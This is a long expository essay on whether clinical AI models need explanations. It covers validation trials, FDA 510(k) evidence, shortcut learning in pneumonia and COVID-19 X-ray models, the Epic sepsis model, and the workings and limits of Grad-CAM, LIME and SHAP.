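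A model might be most valuable in the remaining cases. It might combine patterns from many data sets to find a promising treatment that no published trial has tested for the patient's condition. The doctor then has nothing to check the recommendation against. But if a randomised trial had shown that patients did better when their doctors followed the model's recommendations, then on the validation view she would have good grounds to follow the model. Chan would still tell her not to, unless her patient was desperate, because she could not explain the treatment to the patient. More evidence of accuracy will not settle this disagreement, because it is about what doctors owe their patients.

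Cinà and colleagues object that medicine does not treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways that someone has to control. They argue that medicine already requires people who use complex tools to know something about how they work. They add that current practice may not be a good standard, since it would be better to understand why treatments work.

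The X-ray example is apt, but it supports the need for training more clearly than the need for explanations. A radiographer has to know how movement, bad positioning or a wrong exposure spoils an image, but does not need a reason for each grey patch on the film. Drugs are also less different than Cinà and colleagues suggest. Scientists still do not fully understand how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, and hospitals manage the danger by letting only trained staff give them and having those staff watch the patient throughout. One remaining difference is that physicists understand an X-ray machine completely, even if the radiographer does not, while there may be no one who understands a deep neural network that well.

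A drug also acts directly on the body, and most of its effect does not depend on what the doctor thinks of it, whereas a risk score has no effect until somebody acts on it. Babic and colleagues therefore say that the effectiveness of an AI device depends largely on its users, some of whom defer to software too readily while others distrust it. The closest parallel among drugs is that many patients do not take their pills as directed. Drug trials account for this by comparing everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the alternative, whether or not they took their pills. A trial of an AI system can likewise account for its users by including them, as the Swedish breast screening trial did.

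Testing an AI model only on stored records is closer to a laboratory test of a drug than to a clinical trial. Even a trial's result may not hold at a hospital whose staff are less experienced or more hurried than those in the trial.

### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Philosophers of medicine have long disputed how much a missing mechanism matters. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed what others call the Russo–Williamson thesis. As Mattioli and Pelillo summarise it, a causal claim needs both statistical evidence that the effect depends on the cause and evidence of a mechanism that links them. Statistics alone can mislead, since people who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often than other people even though lighters do not cause it. A mechanism alone can also mislead, as the theory behind radical mastectomy did.

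Critics such as the philosopher Jeremy Howick answer that good comparative studies can be enough on their own. In a large randomised trial, a hidden factor like smoking is unlikely to explain the result. Critics can also point to the harm done by waiting for a mechanism. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, had the staff of a maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths from childbed fever fell steeply. Many colleagues rejected his conclusion, partly because his explanation fitted no accepted theory of disease. If doctors should withhold belief until they have a mechanism, those colleagues had some justification, even though women kept dying in the meantime.

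Other philosophers, including Phyllis Illari, have read the thesis less strictly, as saying that doctors need evidence that some mechanism exists but not a full account of it. Lithium easily meets this requirement because it reaches the brain and changes the chemistry of nerve cells, even if nobody knows which change makes it work.

A defender of opaque AI could accept even a fairly strict requirement to know the mechanism behind a causal claim. The causal claim that matters on the surgical ward is that using the sepsis model saves lives, and its mechanism is familiar because an earlier warning can lead to earlier antibiotics. It is unclear why the model's flags tend to pick out patients with sepsis, but that connection need not be causal, just as sailors are right to heed a falling barometer even though it doesn't cause storms.

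An unknown mechanism matters more when a new hospital wants to use the model. The philosopher Daniel Steel has argued that knowing a mechanism helps researchers extend a causal finding from one population to another, such as from rats to people, because they can compare the two populations at the steps where they are most likely to differ. Staff at the new hospital would want to know whether the sepsis flags depend on heart rate, which means much the same everywhere, or on how often nurses at the first hospital ordered a certain blood test. Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson have replied that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete, and that a mechanism may itself work differently in the new population.

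For AI, the reply is partly persuasive, because testing the model at the second hospital would answer the question more directly than any theory about the model. But a test takes time, and a hospital cannot repeat it after every change of equipment or routine. Knowing something about what the model relies on would help staff decide which changes require a new test. This is a much stronger reason for developers and hospital engineers to understand the model than for giving the doctor an explanation with every flag.

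### The evidence behind authorised devices

The comparison with drugs also assumes that AI models come with evidence of the same quality. In the United States, most do not. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and has put most AI devices in the middle one. These devices usually reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technology and performance test results. The manufacturer does not usually have to run a clinical trial. A device of low or moderate risk that has no equivalent on the market can use a second route, called De Novo. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which does require clinical evidence.

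Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,614 devices on the FDA's list in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. About 96% of them (1,553) came through 510(k), which normally involves no trial. Another 40 came through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. None of the devices uses generative AI, and 1,230 are for radiology.

The maker of a new drug has to provide "substantial evidence" of safety and effectiveness, usually from large randomised trials. The 510(k) route, which clears a device on the basis of equivalence to an older one, is more like the approval of generic drugs, whose makers do not have to repeat the original trials. But a generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, which was tested on patients. Two neural networks with the same purpose and similar scores can have quite different weights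 and make different mistakes. The older device may also have reached the market by equivalence to a still older one. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) warn that gaps in the evidence can pass down such a chain, in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

One study of the 1,357 devices on the market by December 2025 found registered trials for only 34. Of those trials, 30 were prospective and four retrospective. Most measured accuracy or another indirect result, and only three had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In radiology, three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial.

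These figures are probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues used public databases, found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They could easily have missed trials that independent researchers began after a device was on sale. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, used a broader count that included any clinical performance study reported in the FDA's documents. Of 903 devices listed by August 2024, 505 had such a study, 218 were reported to have none, and 180 had no information either way. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective but not randomised, 12 were randomised, and 259 had no design reported. Even on this broader count, little more than 1% of the 903 devices had a study identified as randomised.

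Few manufacturers tested their models together with clinicians. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* covers 717 radiology devices with submission documents up to June 2024. Manufacturers had tested only 33 (5%) prospectively and 56 (8%) with a human in the loop.

Windecker and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices. Only 30% of the recalled devices had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of the rest. But 67% of the recalled devices combined software with hardware, compared with 24% of the others, so the recalls may have more to do with faulty equipment than with untested algorithms.

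Not every device needs a drug-style trial. Many perform modest tasks, and demanding proof that a program for sharpening scans reduces deaths would be excessive. Regulators do not demand that proof for every new X-ray machine. Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of devices without AI, so they cannot show that AI devices are worse tested than others. But their finding that very few AI devices have the kind of evidence a new drug needs weakens the suggestion by Babic and colleagues that a doctor can trust a model on the regulator's authority, as she trusts an approved drug. If the FDA cleared the sepsis model on her ward through 510(k), it may have compared the model with an older program without ever seeing a trial in which patients did better because of the model.

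## Which errors can pass validation, and would an explanation reveal them?

Testing a model on stored records reveals a fault only if the fault causes wrong answers on those records. The safety argument for explanation concerns the faults that such tests miss. If the training patients and the test patients share a misleading pattern, a model that relies on it will score well on both, and correcting the fault may even lower the score. Someone who could see what the model relies on might object before it harmed a patient. The best-known example comes from a pneumonia study of the 1990s.

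### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers from several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The researchers compared models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of records, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.77. On a second set, the network was ahead by only about 0.02.

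The team was also testing a system that learned readable rules, though it was less accurate than the network. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the researchers asked them about the rule. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get help faster. Because of this care, they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

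Held-out data could not expose the problem, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma do, because they receive intensive care, and that 20% of those with asthma would die if they were sent home. A model that predicts a 5% risk for patients with asthma is right about both the training and the held-out patients, because the same hospitals treated them in the same way. The prediction would also match records from another hospital that sent these patients to intensive care, and the results of a prospective test in which clinicians never saw the output. It becomes false only when a hospital acts on it and sends people with asthma home.

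The team decided the neural network was too risky for a clinical trial. They were sure it had learned the asthma pattern too, but they knew several ways to correct that, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. They were more worried about what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home. The team went ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

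Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second set of records, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. They trained models on 9,847 patients, using 46 features per patient, and tested them on the other 4,352. They preferred a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate risk score for each feature, so a doctor can inspect each feature's contribution as a graph. The GAM had an AUC of 0.854, and a version that also scored some pairs of features reached 0.858. Two black-box models, each built from many decision trees, scored 0.849 and 0.846, and logistic regression scored 0.843.

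The asthma pattern appeared again, and the graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody in the 1990s had noticed either of these two additional patterns. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape, which led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the records had apparently treated that whole range as normal and entered it as zero, the value recorded for 91% of patients. If a hospital entered a real pulse of 80, the model would be using a value absent from its training data. A test on records coded the same way would not reveal this problem.

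The story is strong evidence that a model can score well on held-out patients and still have learned a dangerous pattern. It is weaker evidence for explaining black boxes, because nobody looked inside the neural network. The researchers found the pattern in a readable model trained on the same data and inferred that the network shared it. That inference is plausible. *GAM Changer* (2021), a paper on a tool for editing GAMs, reports that two black boxes trained on the same pneumonia data share a GAM's odd pattern in how predicted risk changes with age, and that the pattern is harder to detect in the black boxes. A developer could therefore use a GAM to look for problems in the data and still deploy a black box.

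### London's reply

London answers that the network correctly ranked patients' risk under the care that hospitals actually gave, which is what the records could show. Patients with asthma were less likely to die under that care, so ranking them as low-risk was "actuarially correct". A hospital could use such a ranking to find patients who might need more than standard care. Deciding whom to admit is a different task, because it requires estimating what would happen without treatment. London adds that the same problem applies beyond asthma, since every outcome in the records partly reflects the treatment that patient received. With detailed information about treatment, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) similarly says that adding a feature closely correlated with asthma and retraining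 the model would probably make asthma by itself appear to raise the risk.

In 2017, before London's essay appeared, Caruana also pointed out that whether a model is correct depends on its use. An insurer estimating how much money to set aside for patients' future care would get better forecasts from a model that includes the asthma pattern.

London's diagnosis is right, and it weakens the claim that only an explanation could have exposed the fault. Anyone who asked how hospitals had treated the patients in the records might have foreseen it. London's conditions would also have kept the network out of clinical use until a trial had tested it for deciding admissions. But such a trial would have exposed the fault by sending people with asthma home and counting how many died. If the trial included few people with asthma, a benefit to other patients could have hidden those deaths in the overall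 result.

Doctors also cannot identify which patients are in danger just by knowing that treatment distorts the records. The doctors could explain the asthma rule once they saw it, but nobody noticed the patterns for lung disease and chest pain for two decades. The graphs gave doctors a short list of patient groups to investigate.

They could not supply the correct risk for those groups. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that removes the effect of asthma from a pneumonia model, and calls it conservative because asthma arguably ought to raise the risk. Nobody can tell from the records by how much, because so many patients with asthma received intensive care. Caruana says that deleting the asthma column before training doesn't solve the problem either, because other entries, such as wheezing, might stand in for asthma unnoticed. He prefers to keep such variables in a model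 that people can read and edit.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Image models can take shortcuts by relying on features that accompany a disease in the data but are not signs of it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays to train and test neural networks. The images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

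The 0.931 overstated how well the network performed even at the hospitals the images came from. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. It scored higher on the mixture because it could raise its score by rating every Mount Sinai image as riskier. Zech and colleagues calculated that a rule based only on the hospital would score 0.861. They also trained a network to identify where an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token in the picture to mark left or right, and the tokens often differed between hospitals, but most other regions of the image also revealed the source.

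To test whether a pneumonia network would exploit this, the researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each place. The overall rate of pneumonia was the same in every group, and only the share of cases from each place varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out images | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

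When the hospital predicted pneumonia more strongly, the network did better on the usual test and worse on the images from Indiana. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those figures are imprecise, but the growing gap is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict the disease.

External testing and separate scoring for each hospital exposed this fault. Explanations contributed little. The study's heat maps came from the network that identified the hospital, not the one that detected pneumonia.

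Training and testing at a single hospital would not remove the danger. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), and the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. The researchers noticed the differences in the images only when they looked through them by hand.

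The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Developers had built training sets with X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did the same to study the result in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), combining 408 images of infected patients from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 images of uninfected patients from the NIH. In such data, any difference between the sources separates the two groups perfectly, so a system can "just learn to recognize datasets", as Janizek explains in the University of Washington's *Allen School researchers discover medical AI models rely on shortcuts* (2021).

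DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on a second collection, in which all the images came from one region of Spain. Networks trained on either collection had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same collection, but AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other collection.

The external tests showed that something was wrong, and explanations helped identify the cause. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows drawn on the images, and the images' edges. The researchers then trained other networks to make an uninfected patient's X-ray resemble an infected patient's. These networks changed the lungs, but often the markers and borders too. Finally, the researchers swapped the markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. A marker typical of the infected group raised the predicted odds of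 COVID-19, one typical of the uninfected group lowered them, and both effects were larger than those of swapping random patches. This experiment is the best evidence of the cause, because a heat map can misrepresent what a network relies on.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that clinical use should require explanations, because some shortcuts also work at a new hospital. For example, networks could identify a patient's sex in both collections. If men are infected more often than women at both hospitals, a network that relies partly on sex will do well in the external test too. The warning about external tests is sound, but the study offers weaker support for requiring explanations, because the external tests revealed the large failure and the researchers needed a further experiment to confirm what the explanations had suggested.

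### Weak spots behind a good average

A shortcut that works at every hospital can still fail the patients who most need a diagnosis. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung can collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube into the chest, and many NIH images of the condition show a patient who already has one. A network could learn to detect the tubes and score well wherever doctors use them. It might then miss a collapsed lung in an emergency department patient who doesn't have a tube yet.

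Suppose a test set contains 1,000 X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax, of whom 900 already have a chest tube and 100 do not. (The figures are invented.) The network detects 95% of the treated cases (855) and 50% of the untreated ones (50), so its overall sensitivity is 90.5%. A hospital that sees only this figure might buy the network for its emergency department, where most patients have no tube and the sensitivity would be close to 50%.

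As with the two sorts of sepsis flag earlier, testers who suspect the weakness can score the network on each group separately, but they need enough cases. If the test set had only ten untreated patients and the network detected five, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 19% to 81%. Testers also need to know which patients had a tube, and a hospital's database is more likely to include a patient's age and sex than whether a tube is visible in the X-ray. Heat maps that highlighted the tube in one image after another could prompt them to check.

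### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical-records software company, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* and found an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, which adds that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considers too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

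This first version was proprietary but not complex. It was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and some of its inputs concerned antibiotics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these inputs may have contributed to the model's poor performance. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a high score may partly repeat that suspicion. Ordinary outside testing revealed the low accuracy. A published list of inputs, a form of system-level transparency, could have warned hospitals about the antibiotic inputs without explaining any single alert.

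The sepsis model's results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a similar problem across Epic's prediction tools, which generally performed worse and less consistently than the company's figures suggested.

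In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model. It is more complex than the first, combining many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own records. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, and the new one was better at every site. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

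The good AUCs leave out an important group of patients. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour. The excluded patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. For the remaining patients, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours.

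There are so many false alarms partly because sepsis is uncommon, which lowers the positive predictive value, as in the earlier ward example. This happens even when a model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, as these invented figures for two wards of 1,000 patients each show.

| | Condition in 20% of patients | Condition in 2% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
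| Correct flags | 180 | 18 |
| False flags | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 16% |

No explanation of the model would reveal this drop, because the model does the same calculation on both wards. A hospital can predict the drop from its own rate of disease only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they may not. After exclusions, the sepsis rate was 1.8% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 4.1% at the University of Michigan. Yet the positive predictive value was higher at MetroHealth (20% against 13%), because specificity was 96% there and 83% in Michigan. Wong and colleagues therefore want every hospital to test the model on its own patients.

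Hospitals also need to keep checking a model after they install it, but its alerts can distort the results. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both, which would make the prediction look correct. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the measured accuracy, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived. Early treatment could also prevent sepsis and make the alert look false. Monitoring is better at detecting abrupt changes, such as a jump in alerts after a laboratory changes its equipment. Neither this study nor ordinary monitoring of accuracy can show whether the alerts save lives.

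### Explanations as a tool for auditors

Subgroup tests can reveal a weakness in any group that someone thought to identify, external tests can reveal a shortcut that fails at the new site, and monitoring can catch a model that gets worse. The asthma pattern could pass all of these checks as long as doctors kept treating asthmatic patients as before. Reliance on chest tubes could also pass if nobody separated the images with tubes from those without. In both cases, seeing what the model relies on would help mainly by showing testers what to investigate.

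This use of explanation requires no change to bedside care. Cinà and colleagues argue that developers could discard a clinically implausible model before spending time and money on a trial. An explanation could also help researchers decide which patient characteristics to balance between a trial's two groups. Cinà and colleagues see a role for clinicians too, at least with health records, where an input such as blood glucose has a clear meaning. A doctor who notices an odd reason for one prediction could report it, which might help uncover a wider fault.

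Implausibility is an imperfect sign of error, because the asthma pattern seemed implausible and was true. Routinely discarding models whose reasons are surprising would sometimes lose a real discovery, and it would miss faults that look sensible. An auditor can avoid both mistakes by treating each explanation as a hypothesis and testing it. This suits heat maps, which, according to *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, are better at showing that a model has the wrong focus than at explaining its output. For example, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found that heat maps for one network highlighted the lower lungs but also heart-monitor wires and annotations, and describes the wires and annotations only as possible shortcuts.

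*From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on a model that estimates the risk from colorectal cancer using microscope images of tissue. Earlier analyses suggested the model gives higher scores to aggressive tumour growth and to tumour cells invading fat, and lower scores to orderly tissue and to areas with many immune cells. The researchers moved a small window across the images so that one feature at a time came into view, and recorded how the score changed.

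Fat cells among tumour cells raised the score, as expected. But healthy glands often raised it, contrary to the explanation. Immune cells lowered it in some places and raised it in others. The researchers warn that the glands may cause problems on slides with little tumour and much normal tissue. An overall accuracy figure would not have shown which slides were at risk.

They also measured how well the explanation predicted the model's behaviour. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, described 132 image patches and used the explanation to predict whether the cancer model had scored each one high or low, achieving an AUC of 0.62. A much cruder explanation, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it, did equally well, and an absurd one about cows and camels scored 0.55. On the 29 patches with the most extreme scores, the detailed explanation reached 0.79 and the crude one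 0.77.

GPT-4o's limited ability to read medical images may account for part of the shortfall, and a newer model might do better. The study also covered only one cancer model. Still, an explanation that predicts so little of a model's behaviour can help auditors find a fault, but it can't show that there are no others.

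## Do after-the-fact explanations describe what the model did?

Auditors can tolerate some misleading explanations if they treat each one as a hypothesis to test. A doctor who sees an explanation beside a patient's risk score rarely has time to test it, and will usually assume it describes how the model reached that score. Whether that assumption is correct depends on what the explanation software calculates.

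### Heat maps from gradients

The simplest kind of heat map starts from one image and one output, such as a chest X-ray and a neural network's score for pneumonia. For every pixel, the software calculates how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This rate of change is the gradient, ∂S/∂x, where S is the score and x is the pixel's value. The software then colours the pixels with the largest gradients.

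A gradient measures how sensitive a model's score is to a small change in a feature, which can differ from how much the feature contributed to the score. Suppose a risk score rises with a patient's blood lactate up to a level of 4, then stays flat. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen.) For a patient with a lactate of 8, a small change in lactate wouldn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero even if lactate is the only reason the score is high. Some methods reduce this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

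*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that is now common in medical imaging. It takes gradients inside the network instead of at the pixels:

1. The network processes the image. One of its late layers produces many small grids, called feature maps, each of which records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place.
2. For each grid, the software calculates the gradient of the diagnosis score with respect to every cell and averages the results. The average is that grid's weight.
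3. The software multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the grids together.
4. It sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the image.

In symbols, the heat map is ReLU(Σ αₖFₖ), where Fₖ is a grid of one pattern's strength across the image, αₖ is that pattern's weight, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two patterns have weights of 2 and −1. Where their strengths are 3 and 1, the heat is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Where their strengths are 0 and 4, the total is −4, so the map is blank there and a doctor cannot tell that the area counted against the diagnosis. The map is also coarse. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, an image 384 pixels wide shrinks to a grid 12 cells wide by the last convolutional layer.

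### LIME fits a simple model around one patient

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the method behind the brain-scan maps that Hildt describes. Their first example is a model that predicts flu. To explain its prediction for one patient, LIME goes through these steps:

1. It turns the patient's record into features that it can switch on or off, such as "sneeze" and "headache". In an image, the features are patches of similar pixels, and switching one off turns it grey.
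2. It makes thousands of copies of the record with random selections of features switched off.
3. It runs the black box on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the real patient and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. It fits a linear model with a limited number of features to the weighted outputs. The coefficients of this simple model are the explanation.

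In the flu example, sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

Ribeiro and colleagues admit that a black box that behaves very irregularly even for cases similar to the patient's may have no faithful explanation of this form. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the result to the user. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that, for one classifier, LIME's simple model typically accounted for about 54% of the variation in the output around a case, and for less than half of it in a fifth of cases. A doctor who knew this would read the bars on her screen differently.

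The explanation also depends partly on chance, because the copies are random. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this, but *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that small changes in the sampling can produce different explanations for the same patient.

### SHAP divides the credit

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The software starts from a baseline, adds the patient's features one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. The change can depend on the order, so it averages over all possible orders. With n features, the score for feature i is

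φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here S is a set of features already added, f(S) is the model's output when it has only those features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. The sum runs over every possible S.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only SHAP scores have all three of the following desirable properties. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and the baseline. A missing feature scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much in every combination with other features, that feature's score does not fall. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP substitutes values from other patients. The usual shortcut treats features as independent, which can produce impossible patients, such as an 80-kilogram newborn.

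Two invented sepsis alarms use only fever and high lactate. The strict alarm sounds if a patient has both signs, and the lenient one sounds if the patient has at least one. Each alarm's output is 1 if it sounds and 0 if it doesn't, and the baseline is a patient with neither sign. A patient on the ward has both signs, so both alarms sound.

| Order of adding the signs | Strict alarm: fever / lactate | Lenient alarm: fever / lactate |
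|---|---|---|
| Fever, then lactate | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Lactate, then fever | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

The two alarms give identical explanations, but only the lenient one sounds for a patient with fever alone. If the laboratory reports that the lactate sample stood too long and the reading is worthless, a flag from the strict alarm is no longer justified, whereas the lenient alarm would have flagged the patient for the fever anyway. The doctor sees 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so can't tell from those scores whether the flag is still justified.

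The calculation is correct, and the scores add up to 1, as they should. Checking the sum does not help, because *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* found that SHAP's sums matched almost perfectly in all 3,240 explanations, and attributes this to how the method constructs them.

A different set-up can give the two alarms different scores. If the baseline is an average over patients, and 10% of them have each sign, independently of the other, each sign scores 0.495 under the strict alarm and 0.405 under the lenient one. LIME gives each sign 0.5 for both alarms if it weights all copies equally. If each missing sign halves a copy's weight, LIME gives each sign 0.67 for the strict alarm and 0.33 for the lenient one. But a doctor sees the scores for only one alarm and could not work out its rule from them.

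Lundberg and Lee defend SHAP partly with a test on people. They described a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. Participants then divided the credit for a score of 2 between the two symptoms, and their answers agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME. SHAP uses Shapley values, which give each symptom +1, even though removing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5. The participants already knew the scoring rule, so their agreement is evidence that the division seems fair, but not that a doctor who sees only the division could work out the rule.

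One remedy is to report more than one number per feature. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's own effect from its effects in combination with others. Under the strict alarm, fever and lactate would each score 0 alone, and the pair would score +1. Under the lenient alarm, each would score 1 alone, and the pair would score −1 because the second sign adds nothing. These scores distinguish the two alarms, but the list soon becomes too long to read. The 46 features in Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model form 1,035 pairs, before counting groups of three or more. In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024), a method that scores combinations of every size produced 2,516 coefficients and took 30 minutes. The paper's own method scores selected groups of features in under a second, but gives up some of that detail.

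The two alarms are a simple example of a general result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that SHAP and similar methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how neural networks and other flexible models behave. The proof shows only that such failures are possible, so SHAP may still be informative about many actual models. They add that when a user has a specific question, rerunning the model on changed inputs can work better than a complex attribution method.

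The doctor could answer her question by entering a normal lactate and seeing whether the alarm still sounds. A single run would show which rule applies. Babic and colleagues similarly recommend letting users request outputs for altered inputs. This is harder with an image, because a radiologist cannot easily enter the same X-ray without the suspicious shadow.

### Where, but not what

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, object to explanations for individual patients. In Cinà and colleagues' summary of the argument, explanations can be useful for studying a system in general, but users often cannot tell whether an explanation for a single patient is sensible and have to rely on unwarranted intuition.

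A heat map marks a place on an image without showing what the network found there. Suppose a network reports pneumonia and the map is red over the lower right lung, where the X-ray contains a faint haze, the edge of a rib and a monitor wire. A radiologist who sees the haze will probably assume that the network responded to it, but the map could look the same if the network had responded to the wire. Schirris and colleagues therefore call a heat map a measurement, not an explanation. They compare it to viewing a mitochondrion, a structure inside cells, through a nineteenth-century microscope, which showed its striped shape but not its role in producing energy.

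An auditor has the same maps but can look at hundreds of them and run experiments. In a text example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a program that distinguished messages about Christianity from those about atheism classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", a word from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Anyone could then confirm the fault by counting words. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, likewise recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems.

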